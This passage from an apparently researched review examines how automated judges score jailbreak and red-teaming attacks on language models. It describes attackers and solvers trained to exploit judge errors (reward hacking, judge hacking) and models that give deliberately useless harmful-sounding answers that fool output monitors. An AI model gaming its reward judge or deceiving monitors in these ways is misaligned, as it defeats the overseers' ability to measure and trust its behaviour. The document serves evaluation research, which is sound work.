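Rahman and colleagues correct the average attack success rate of 70.6% for judge error using the formula for a single verdict, with a false-positive rate of 12% and a false-negative rate of 15%. They report a corrected rate of about 70%, but their own numbers give (0.706 − 0.12)/0.73, or about 80%. Neither figure accounts for the fact that one false severe verdict, out of as many as 24, is enough to end the search.

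The estimated rate of false severe verdicts is about 5%. If that rate applied independently to each of 24 verdicts, a target that never complied would still have an attack success rate (ASR) of 71%, and the attack would fail on only about 29% of goals. Against Llama-3.1-8B, ATTCK-R failed on 55% of the goals, so false severe verdicts must either be rarer than 5% or cluster in certain conversations.

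In the paper's closest comparison, ATTCK-R scores 70.6% and a rival called X-Teaming scores 67.2%. The error analysis assumes that all attacks had the same judge, but according to the appendix, X-Teaming kept its own GPT-4o judge and the researchers converted its scores to their scale. This difference in judging could easily account for the 3.4-point lead.

### Judging again and asking again

Even if the judge correctly accepted a response, one acceptance doesn't show how often the prompt works. Regrading the same response shows whether the judge is consistent. Sending the same prompt again and grading the new response shows how reliably the prompt works, although any inconsistency in the judge also affects this result.

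In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) describe a prompt that worked in only 5 of 10 attempts, although the attack behind it had an ASR of 80% on paper. They tested four attacks, including PAIR and TAP, on five open-weight models, with two versions of Llama Guard as judges. They propose counting a success only if all of *k* verdicts are "harmful":

$$\mathrm{CAS}(r,k)=\prod_{j=1}^{k} r_j$$

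Here *r*ⱼ is 1 if verdict *j* is "harmful" and 0 if not, so a single 0 makes the product 0. CAS stands for "consistency for attack success".

In one paper, requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 points. For PAIR, it fell from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when the researchers set the judge's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero, so it is mostly not evidence that the prompts often fail when rerun. If the target had written a new response each time, some variation should have remained. The ten verdicts therefore seem to concern the same response, although parts of the paper describe generating new ones.

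Requiring a response to pass the judge ten times in a row also eliminates real successes, so a test of this kind doesn't support Monteuuis and colleagues' conclusion that a single verdict overstates success. If the judge recognises a real success 95% of the time and its misses are random, the response has about a 60% chance of passing all ten times. One fresh verdict per response gives an unbiased estimate of how often the judge accepts such responses. The inflation comes from reusing the verdict that ended the search, a case of the winner's curse.

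In their other experiment, they sent each candidate prompt to the target up to ten times during the search, with different random seeds, and kept it only if the judge called every response harmful. Prompts selected this way scored 12 to 30 points higher in the later ten-verdict test than prompts accepted after one response. This is better evidence that accepting a prompt after one response often selects an unreliable prompt or a borderline response, though it doesn't distinguish between the two.

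The search also takes more work under the stricter rule, because it can try up to 10,000 candidates in the simplest of the four attacks before one passes. The number of prompts may also be small. The main text mentions 10, while the appendix calculates its confidence intervals for 1,000.

*Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) takes a more direct approach by running each attack several times against a target with varying random seeds and reporting its expected success rate, called the attack's discoverability. For the library, this would distinguish a prompt that reveals the ending in half of all conversations from one that does so once in a thousand, whereas a count of goals met treats the two alike.

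Setting the target's temperature to zero, as Chao and colleagues did in the first PAIR experiments, makes its responses more repeatable but does not guarantee identical ones. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts, ten times each, to two commercial models at temperature zero. The responses were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

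## What do human labels show about the successes that judges count?

People have to read the responses a judge accepted to find out how many are false successes, because the judge's own verdicts can't show this. Researchers who did so have reported that some judges are right nine times out of ten while others do little better than chance. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in which responses people read.

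### Labelling only what a judge accepted

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They picked 100 requests at random from HarmBench and used five methods to attack four open-weight models (Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27-B and Qwen-3-32B). Labellers saw the original request and the response, and rated the response from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more, which includes partial compliance with many caveats, counted as harmful.

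Most attempts end in an obvious refusal, and one of the five attacks can make 10,000 attempts per request. To save effort, the researchers first ran a trained version of the StrongREJECT judge on every response and kept only those that scored above 0.5. The labels therefore cover only responses that one judge had already accepted.

People rated 1,437 of these 6,642 responses harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper gives the shares as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but these must be swapped, because 1,437 is 22% of 6,642 and the paper also reports that the number of responses falls as the rating rises from 1 to 5. Nearly four in five of the accepted responses were therefore false successes. The sample mixes attacks and targets in unequal numbers, so the 22% does not estimate StrongREJECT's precision on any one attack.

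Labelling errors are unlikely to explain such a low figure. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and used the data-labelling service Labelbox for the other 4,272. When they reviewed 90 of the Labelbox assignments, they agreed with 95% of the decisions about whether a response was harmful. However, the scale has no rating for garbled or irrelevant answers, so some of those were presumably counted as refusals.

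A later paper, *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), took a similar approach but raised StrongREJECT's threshold to 0.8. One of its targets had Circuit Breakers, a defence that makes a model answer harmful requests with incoherent text. For one attack on this target, StrongREJECT accepted only 65 responses, so the annotator could read all of them. The ASR fell from 36.7% to 11.7%, which matches a drop from 22 to 7 of the 60 goals in the paper's training set. The correction was smaller for the less robust targets.

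### How the five attacks involve a judge

Schwinn and colleagues chose attacks that relate to a judge in different ways. They class direct prompting, GCG and PAIR as free of judge hacking. Direct prompting sends the plain request repeatedly. GCG appends a string of characters to the request and alters the string step by step to make an affirmative reply more likely.

Best-of-N is an example of what the researchers call implicit judge hacking. It randomly changes individual characters in the request, tries again up to 10,000 times and keeps the response that a judge scores as most likely to be harmful, so it has many chances to collect a false positive. GCG-REINFORCE is an example of explicit judge hacking, because it alters GCG's string to raise a judge's score. The researchers stress that nobody designed any of these attacks to fool a judge.

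PAIR is in the wrong group, since the paper itself describes it as refining its prompts with feedback from a safety judge, as the original design did. Direct prompting is not a clean baseline either, because repeated sampling can also accumulate false positives. Every labelled response had to pass StrongREJECT, so a judge selected the sample for all five attacks. The study therefore can't show how often judges err on attacks that no judge has influenced.

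### Close to chance

Four other safety judges graded the labelled responses: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. To measure their accuracy, Schwinn and colleagues balanced the data so that each pairing of attack and target had equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. This left 2,746 responses, on which guessing would score 50%. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text but 53% according to a figure caption.

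Accuracy varied with the target as well as the attack. On responses to direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for Gemma-27-B. Direct prompting doesn't optimise anything, yet it was among the hardest attacks to judge on Llama-3.1-8B, so optimisation can't be the only reason for the poor accuracy.

A threshold for success that is too high or too low could by itself bring a judge's accuracy near 50%. Schwinn and colleagues tested for this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so a perfect judge has an AUROC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG,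 so moving its threshold would not have helped much.

Those two attacks are also the closest the study comes to a controlled comparison, since GCG-REINFORCE is GCG with a judge's feedback added. Judge hacking would produce a drop like the one from 0.64 to 0.48, but this result covers only one judge and one target, and the samples may be small. The researchers guarantee only 105 labels for each pairing of attack and target. With that many labels, about a fifth of them harmful, each AUROC would have a standard error of roughly 0.07, so the gap of 0.16 could be chance.

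The accuracies do help to answer a practical question, which is how much a second judge adds when it re-scores responses that a first judge accepted. On balanced data, accuracy is

$$\frac{\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{2}$$

where both rates now refer to responses that StrongREJECT had accepted. If accuracy is 50%, the two rates are equal, so the second judge accepts real and false successes equally often. Re-scoring then lowers the ASR but leaves precision where it was. If accuracy is 55%, the true-positive rate is 10 points higher than the false-positive rate. A second judge that accepted 60% of the real successes and 50% of the false ones would raise precision from 22% to only 25%.

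### Judges that make the same mistakes

Iyengar's evidence that model judges share errors came from mathematics, but Schwinn and colleagues provide evidence from red teaming. On responses that three of their four judges all got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell from 50–60% to roughly 20–30%. If the judges erred independently, its accuracy would not have changed.

The benchmark JudgeStressTest consists of the 971 responses on which at most one of the four judges was right. If these come from the same 2,746 balanced responses, they make up 35% of that set. If four independent judges were each right 55% of the time, at most one would be right on about 24% of responses.

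The researchers also tested whether agreement among judges is a sign that they are right. If *p* is the share of judges that call a response harmful, their concordance score is

$$S = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Agreement among four judges scores 1 if their verdict is unanimous, 0.19 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. For several requests, the average agreement score was close to 1, but the judges consistently disagreed with the human labels. Averaging the scores the judges gave did not produce a clear correlation with the human ratings either.

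The other judges may share these errors simply because they accepted most of the responses, all of which had looked harmful enough to pass StrongREJECT, and not because of a subtle common blind spot. Four judges that accepted everything would each score 50% on balanced data, would always be unanimous, and would all be wrong about the same half of the responses. Combining them in a panel would not help, whatever the cause of their agreement.

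Schwinn and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by testing only the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate. On this subset, called ReliableBench, the judges' average accuracy rises to 70%. Some of the gain is probably due to a winner's curse, because the same labels were used to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. The subset also leaves out the requests that judges grade least accurately, so a good score on it is weak evidence about those requests.

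### Does optimisation produce harm or only better scores?

Schwinn and colleagues also tracked the human ratings during each attack. Rated harmfulness stayed largely flat, and they suggest that the attacks may be optimising noise specific to the judge. Their sample can't support that conclusion because it leaves out the responses that StrongREJECT rejected.

Suppose that StrongREJECT accepts 1% of the library chatbot's responses at the start of an attack and 60% at the end, and that at both points half of the accepted responses name the niece. The true success rate rises from 0.5% to 30%, but the harmful share of accepted responses stays at 50%. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the filter helps explain why harmfulness starts high and does not increase.

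The judges' scores did not rise consistently either, so the two flat curves are poor evidence of judge hacking. They may even be slight evidence against it, because the harmful share of accepted responses should have fallen if the attacks had been getting better at producing failures that judges count as successes.

The evidence on final success rates is stronger. In the example that Schwinn and colleagues highlight, Best-of-N has the highest ASR of the attacks before correction and the lowest after they multiply each attack's ASR by the judge's precision on that attack. To illustrate with invented numbers, an attack with an ASR of 90% and a precision of 20% falls to 18%, while one with an ASR of 50% and a precision of 60% falls only to 30%.

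This correction suits a search that stops at the first accepted response. Best-of-N can collect many accepted responses for the same goal, and the goal is met if any one of them is a real success. If precision is 20% and errors are independent, ten accepted responses have an 89% chance of including at least one real success. Errors on the same goal are probably not independent, so the true chance would be lower. Still, Best-of-N's fall from first to last place mainly shows that its first accepted response is unreliable, not that it rarely breaks the target. Schwinn and colleagues similarly recommend collecting several accepted responses per goal.

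### Why another study found 90% accuracy

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that the same HarmBench classifier agreed with people 90% of the time on the 596 responses that HarmBench's makers had used to validate it. Three people had labeled each response. Gao also tested three small general-purpose models with a short instruction to answer yes or no.

Gao's figures imply that people labeled about 270 of the 596 responses harmful. We can use this count to calculate each judge's false-positive rate and the share of responses it would report as successes.

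| Judge | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Share reported as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 1% | 3% |

The classifier overstates success and the prompted models understate it, in two cases drastically. Gao did not tune the prompts and concedes that their wording may explain part of the low recall. The prompted models were also small, and Gao left stronger commercial judges such as GPT-4o to future work. The results are a good reason to check a small model before using it as a judge, but they are weak evidence about prompted judges in general.

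The HarmBench classifier allows a more direct comparison, because it scored 90% on Gao's sample and close to 50% on parts of the sample that StrongREJECT had filtered. The same judge can produce both results. For example, a set of 1,000 responses might contain 900 plain refusals that StrongREJECT rejects and 100 responses that it accepts, 22 of which are real successes. A second judge that recognises all 900 refusals but classifies only half of the other 100 responses correctly would have an overall accuracy of 95% and a false-positive rate of 4%. On a balanced sample of the accepted responses, its accuracy would be 50%.

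The filter may not explain the whole difference. Gao's sample came from the team that built the classifier, and the classifier may reflect that team's view of what counts as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy to changes in attacks, targets and topics that earlier validation had ignored. Their design can't separate the effect of these changes from the effect of the filter. To do that, they would have needed labels for a random sample of all responses, including those StrongREJECT rejected.

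An overall accuracy figure like Gao's therefore suits a benchmark that grades one response per goal, but not a second judge that re-scores responses a search has already selected.

### Successes that the judge missed

Labelling only the responses that the judge accepted can only lower the ASR, since it misses real successes that the judge rejected. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) describes a check that could find both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected responses. An annotator labelled 250 responses from across the range of the judge's scores, with extra ones from near the threshold, and the researchers weighted the results to represent the full set. The annotator's labels matched the judge's verdicts on 80% of the sample. Replacing the judge's verdicts with human ones would change the success rates in the four test conditions by between −3.4 and +7.2 percentage points,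 without reversing any of the paper's main comparisons.

That is a much milder result than a fall from first to last place, but this experiment compared fixed ways of presenting an image rather than searching for responses that the judge would accept. Agreement of 80% can be enough for such a comparison if the judge's errors are similar in every condition, which the researchers set out to check.

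In other studies, judges make mostly one kind of error. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that its judge labelled many refusals as compliance but few compliant responses as refusals. The errors of ATTCK-R's judge were more balanced. In a validation sample of 279 responses, Rahman and colleagues found 15 false positives and 18 missed violations. People confirmed 104 of the judge's 119 positive verdicts, a precision of 87%.

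### Small validation samples

Many researchers validate a judge on a small sample and then use it in long searches. For *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), three experts labelled 100 responses. A GPT-4 judge agreed with their majority on 92% of them, with a false-positive rate of 4.8%. A judge that looks for refusal phrases agreed on 62%, with a false-positive rate of 53.2%. Both missed 13.2% of the real successes, so nearly all of the difference in agreement came from false positives.

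This sample is large enough to reject the phrase list but too small to show whether the GPT-4 judge is safe to use in a long search. The percentages imply that the sample contained 62 real failures and that GPT-4 wrongly counted 3 of them as successes. With so few cases, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. If the target never fulfils the goal and the judge's errors are independent, 24 attempts would produce at least one false success 21% of the time at the lower rate and 96% of the time at the upper one.

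The sample would also need to resemble the responses the search produces. If the sample is mostly plain refusals and full compliance, the judge can score well without being tested on the borderline answers that a long search tends to end on.

### Answers that only sound harmful

Human labels also depend on the success criterion. As under HarmBench's rule, Schwinn and colleagues' labellers assessed whether the model intended to comply and did so, not whether the content would work. When comparing judges, Mu counts responses that people marked "partially successful" as successes. The 22% of accepted responses that people called harmful are therefore those that complied, and the share that would help someone cause harm may be smaller.

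In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) describe responses that are hard to label under either criterion. They found that some leading models answer harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but contains subtle errors or is otherwise useless in practice, even when the models have other options. More capable models did this more skilfully, and the tendency varied unpredictably within the same model family. These answers fooled all the tested monitors that read only the model's output.

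Such an answer fails a criterion that requires working content. It arguably also fails one that requires an intention to comply, since the model is refusing in disguise. But a labeller can't see that intention in the text, and will probably record full compliance after reading detailed, confident instructions. If the library's chatbot named the gardener to protect the ending, a labeller who hadn't read the novel would make the same mistake as the judge. Their agreement would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

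Panfilov and colleagues could reliably detect these answers with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. They validated the probes on datasets with verifiable answers. But outside testers of a commercial model usually lack the access to its internals that a probe requires. They would need either labellers expert enough to notice the errors or attack goals whose answers they can check, such as the name of the murderer.

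## What happens when an attacker model is trained on a judge's scores?

Training an attacker on a judge's scores makes it better at whatever raises those scores, whether that is succeeding at the attack or exploiting the judge's mistakes. The attacks described so far mostly use verdicts to choose the next prompt, but training changes the attacker model itself, so whatever it learns about the judge's weaknesses carries over to every later goal.

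### Write, run, score, update

Training an attacker with reinforcement learning repeats four steps. The attacker writes several prompts for a goal, the target responds to each, and the judge scores the responses. An algorithm then updates the attacker so that prompts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues, who used a toxicity classifier as the judge.

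Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each attempt with the others at the same goal. It computes an "advantage" for attempt *i*:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the judge's score for the attempt, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. Training makes the attacker more likely to generate a prompt with a positive advantage and less likely to generate one with a negative advantage.

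Suppose the library's attacker writes eight prompts about one novel and the judge accepts the response to one of them. That prompt gets an advantage of about 2.6, and the other seven get about −0.4 each. If the judge accepts seven of the eight responses, each successful prompt gets only about 0.4, a seventh of what a lone success gets. If the chatbot never gives away the ending of this novel, any lone success must be an error by the judge, and the algorithm gives that error the strongest reinforcement.

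### Chance errors and systematic errors

Training an attacker model on a judge's scores can raise the judge's error rate, as can a search guided by the judge's verdicts, but only if some kinds of prompt lead to errors more often than others.

For example, the attacker might pose as a bookbinder in 2% of its prompts. The chatbot answers these with a confident false name. The judge wrongly accepts half of these answers and 1% of the responses to all other prompts. Without training, the judge accepts about 2% of responses, however long the attacker continues. Suppose instead that each round of training makes each kind of prompt more common in proportion to how often the judge accepts the responses to it. After one round, 51% of prompts feature the bookbinder and the judge accepts 26% of responses. After two rounds, the figures are 98% and 49%, although the chatbot has not revealed any endings.

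If the judge instead erred at random on 2% of responses, every kind of prompt would earn the same reward on average. Training would therefore not favour any kind of prompt, and the acceptance rate would stay near 2%.

Testing the trained attacker on new goals would not reveal the problem, because the bookbinder works just as well on novels that the attacker never trained on. Training also reinforces prompts that really work, as any steered search does.

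### An older result on proxy scores

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) describes the general pattern. Reward models predict how highly people would rate a piece of text. In the study, a fixed "gold" model stood in for the human raters, and smaller proxy models learned from its ratings. When a language model was optimized against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell, which is a measurable example of Goodhart's law.

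*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports that the 2022 study also found that the effect was weaker with larger reward models, but a language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the reward models about as much as one with 1.2 billion.

For red teaming, the shape of the curve matters more than its exact position. If an attacker's true success rate follows the same shape, some training on an imperfect judge will improve the attacker. But a team that stops when the judge's score levels off may have trained well past the point where the true success rate was highest.

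### Reward hacking in an attack study

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences and got success rates above 90% against most of them. They used reinforcement learning against four of the defences. In each session, the attacker model had five rounds to send a text to the defended system and receive the response and a score. Each session's score was the best of the five. After 32 sessions per example, they updated the attacker model using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

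The attacker sometimes found ways to score highly without breaking the defence. One of the four defences, StruQ, is meant to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes. The attack was scored on how likely the model was to output a chosen phrase. When the attacker could choose the phrase as well as the surrounding text, it learned to repeat a string many times, since language models tend to continue repetitions. The resulting high scores were not evidence about StruQ. The scoring did not use a language-model judge, so the problem is not limited to such judges.

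Against two other defences, the score included the HarmBench classifier's verdict, and the reported success rates on HarmBench were 98% and 100%. If the same classifier also decided those rates, as is usual for the benchmark, the rates alone would be weak evidence that the attacks worked. However, Nasr and colleagues write that they manually verified all attacks to make sure that none exploited weaknesses in the scoring. This is the right check for false successes, but in that sentence they don't give the written criterion or the number of attacks that failed the check.

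Reading the attacks is a more reliable way than checking the reward curve to tell whether an attacker has beaten the defence or exploited the judge. Against a defence called Data Sentinel, the score stayed low, then jumped once the attacker had found a few partial successes to refine. The attacker had found a real weakness in the defence, but finding a weakness in the judge could produce the same jump.

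### Experiments with known answers

Measuring an attacker's true success rate throughout training would take many human labels. In school mathematics, a program can compare each final answer with the correct one. Several experiments from 2026 so trained models to solve maths problems with a judge's verdict as the only reward, and used the correct answers to measure the effects of training.

Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, as solvers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters served as judges, in 12 solver-judge pairings. Each judge was given the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer. The table shows the results for the smaller solver after 150 training steps. The first two columns of figures come from 200 problems not used in training. The last column comes from the training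 answers, and its end value is an average over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepts | Judge's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 33% → 11% | 60% → 91% | 45% → 91% |
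| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 28% → 76% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 43% → 99% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | 27% → 89% |

Across all 12 pairings, average accuracy never rose more than 4 points above its starting value. To test whether the judges were responsible, Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The larger solver then gained 5.4 points, so the judges' rewards seem to have held it back. The smaller solver gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its failure to improve under a judge is weak evidence against the judges. Its steep losses are stronger evidence, because it kept its accuracy when rewarded for correct answers but lost nearly all of it under the weakest judge.

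The wrong answers that passed were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted, the solver correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The automatic marking program also made mistakes. Of 300 accepted answers it had marked wrong, 17 were correct, too few to change the overall pattern.

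Within each model family, the larger judge ended with a lower false-positive rate. Judges with a higher AUROC before the attacker was trained also generally ended with lower rates. Size was a poor predictor across families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with different rates. Even the best judge's false-positive rate roughly tripled during the attacker's training.

Wang also tested whether the judge's lead in ability over the solver matters more than its ability alone. In the two comparisons planned to test this, the judge with the larger lead was fooled sooner, which contradicts the idea that a large lead protects a judge. Twelve pairings were too few to settle the question, and only one had a judge smaller than the solver. That judge solved the problems about as well as the solver did, so the experiments provide little evidence about judges clearly weaker than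 the model being trained.

### Which errors does training find?

A judge may have many weaknesses that a model trained on its scores never finds. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which weakness a solver would exploit first. Their judges could see the correct answer and only had to compare it with the solver's. On ordinary answers, the six judges they measured had a balanced accuracy of 93% to 99%, but some still accepted certain worthless replies that contained no mathematics.

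The prediction rests on two quantities. One is how often the solver produces a given kind of worthless reply before training, and the other is how often the judge accepts it. The researchers call their product the exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=N\cdot \hat p\cdot \mathrm{FPR}$$

Exposure is *N* × *p̂* × FPR, the expected number of rewards per training step for a given kind of reply, where *N* is the number of responses per step. In the library example, the bookbinder prompts have a *p̂* of 2% and an FPR of 50%. With the 256 responses per step that Lyu and colleagues used, the exposure would be 2.56 rewards per step.

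They ran 36 main training runs with seven judges. Every ten steps, they counted the wrong answers that the judge accepted and that belonged to a known worthless kind. They recorded exploitation when the share of such answers rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks, which happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the solver first exploited the kind of answer with the highest exposure. That was also the kind the judge accepted most often in only 6 of these runs.

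The solver produced these replies by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers planted 14 kinds of them in about a quarter of the examples they used to prepare it. The three main runs without planted replies showed no exploitation. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two kinds, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and the solver exploited them in all six. The experiments therefore show which weakness training amplifies once the solver has begun to exploit it, but they don't measure how often solvers discover weaknesses unaided.

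All 12 cases of exploitation occurred among the 21 runs with hard problems and planted replies, and none occurred in the 12 runs on easy problems. The solver had originally got the hard problems right only once or twice in eight attempts. The advantage formula may explain the difference, because few other answers in a group earn a reward on hard problems, so an accepted worthless reply counted about 2.6 times as much as on easy ones.

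Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not protect judges from exploitation. One judge scored 97.9% and was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from scored 93.3% and was exploited in one. Fixing a single weakness did not help much either. When the researchers blocked the reply that the solver had exploited first, the solver found another, and the block delayed it by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

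### Do the learned errors fool other judges?

A different judge will expose errors peculiar to the judge used in training, but *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that this check does not always work. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered GSM8K problems, judged its own answers and learned to prefer those it had accepted. The study did not train the model with GRPO, and it kept accuracy low by requiring an answer format that suppressed the model's reasoning. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

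Zhou then had models that had not been used in the training judge the answers from before and after it. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge and from 57% to 77% for a larger Qwen3 model. When the original judge, Llama and Gemma all had to accept an answer, 65% of wrong answers still passed after training, up from 44%, averaged over three runs.

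Because these judges started from very different levels, their increases are easier to compare as shares of the remaining distance to 100%. The original judge covered 73% of that distance, Gemma 65% and Llama only 17%, so the errors transferred much better to Gemma than to Llama. Wang also found that errors learned against the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge hardly transferred to a Llama judge, while those learned against the two larger Qwen judges partly did. This may be because an attacker can exploit flaws specific to a weak judge, but needs generally plausible answers to get past a stronger one.

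Using several judges during training made the problem worse. When Zhou rewarded only answers that all three judges accepted, the solver learned to satisfy all three. The false-positive rate of the larger Qwen3 judge, which was still not used in training, rose from 56% to 85%, although this judge belongs to the same family as one of the three.

However, judge hacking appeared in only three of five training runs when a Gemma model was both solver and judge. Changing the original judge's instructions also reduced its false-positive rate on the trained solver's wrong answers, from 71.9% when it was merely told to recompute the answer to 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before assessing the solver's.

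### From mathematics to red teaming

None of these experiments is red teaming. The solver in them writes the text that the judge reads, but an attacker writes only the prompt, so it can exploit a judge's error only if some prompt gets the target to write the kind of text that the judge misreads. Many errors may therefore be out of reach, though others may be easy to exploit, since targets readily produce confident, useless answers like the one about the gardener. Training an attacker may also find far more real successes, because many different responses can fulfil an attack goal, while a maths problem has one correct answer. The models were also small, and many of the judges accepted a quarter or more of the wrong answers before training began.

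The percentages therefore do not apply to red teaming, but the mechanism should. It requires only that the judge mistakes one kind of failed attack for success more often than others, and that the attacker sometimes produces that kind. The reward can then rise without any rise in real success. Scores for well-defended targets are already the least trustworthy, and training probably makes them worse, because these targets resemble the hard problems, where each error has a larger effect.

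Zhou's remedy is harder to apply here. The judge has to write down an answer, such as "the niece", before looking at the chatbot's response, and it can only do that if it has read the novel. Many attack goals also have no single answer.

### Gains that survive a separate check

The best evidence against pure judge hacking comes from *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to attack other models. A model judge supplied the reward, using grading instructions that another model had written. The training covered 15 goals, such as getting the target to produce insults or product keys.

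On new prompts for these goals, the success rate rose from 33.9% for the untrained attacker to 85% after training, as judged by a larger model given the same kind of instructions. The researchers then tried six new goals, including malware and code that imports non-existent software packages. They scored these attempts with detectors from garak, an open-source testing tool. The detectors use text patterns and other programmed rules, and they played no part in the training. The success rate rose from 20.9% to 29.4% for the attacker version that did best in validation, and another trained version reached 37.8%.

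This result makes it unlikely that the attacker learned only to exploit the model judge's errors. Tricks that work on one language model should not usually trigger programmed rules too, and these goals were also new to the attacker. The researchers found no significant examples of reward hacking in the main experiments.

Even after this test, judge error could account for part of the rise to 85%. The gain was 51 points on the old goals and 8 on the new ones, but the goals and the scoring both changed, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from each. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to score the same responses both ways, or have people label responses to the old goals from before and after training.

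A higher detector score also doesn't have to mean more real success, because a trained attacker can elicit more of what a detector wrongly accepts. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the malware detector checked for code in the response. One of the successes shown is a polite request for a simple network-monitoring script, which the target supplied with a legal warning. An attacker that gets targets to write more code would score higher on such a detector even if the code were harmless. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the detectors can produce both false positives and false negatives and that human evaluation would have been preferable. For some of the new goals, every attacker scored zero, partly because the prompts had drifted from what the detector checked for.

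The smaller experiment also used the detectors as the reward, which typically led to simpler attacks and more reward hacking. Programmed rules are therefore no safer than a model judge once an attacker trains on them. The detectors were useful in the main test because they were kept out of the training.

### Rewards with several conditions

Some newer designs try to make the reward harder to exploit. In June 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues described a reward that multiplies scores for several criteria instead of averaging them. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an average of 0.6 but a product of 0. To earn a substantial reward, a response has to be on topic and either harmful or detailed. A separate score rates the attacker's prompt for coherence and faithfulness to the goal. It drops to zero if the prompt's format suggests that the attacker itself is answering the harmful request.

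Such conditions block shortcuts that fail at least one criterion the judge can assess. They would not stop the bookbinder prompts, because "the gardener" is on topic and a judge that hasn't read the novel cannot detect the error. GPT-4.1 also produced all the judge scores, so an error on one criterion may well come with errors on the others. The study tested which parts of its training method made defended models safer, but not whether multiplying the scores reduced judge hacking.

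The paper used a different judge for the final evaluation than for training, the HarmBench classifier. According to this classifier, the strongest attacker succeeded on 90% to 91% of goals against GPT-4.1, about 31 percentage points more than the same model before training. As with the garak detectors, this is evidence that the attacker learned more than how to get high scores from its training judge, though the figures still include the classifier's false positives.

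The attackers also came to rely on a narrow set of framings. If the final judge misclassifies one of these, the error could affect a large share of the reported successes. That error would also be easier to find, since people would need to read only a few examples of each framing.

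## Do shared model families or shared training data distort the score?

Some judges treat output from their own model family differently. In safety tests the measured effect is small, and it seems more likely to lower the attack success rate (ASR) than to raise it. Shared training data can cause similar errors and is harder to notice, because it can link models from different companies.

### Which way the bias points

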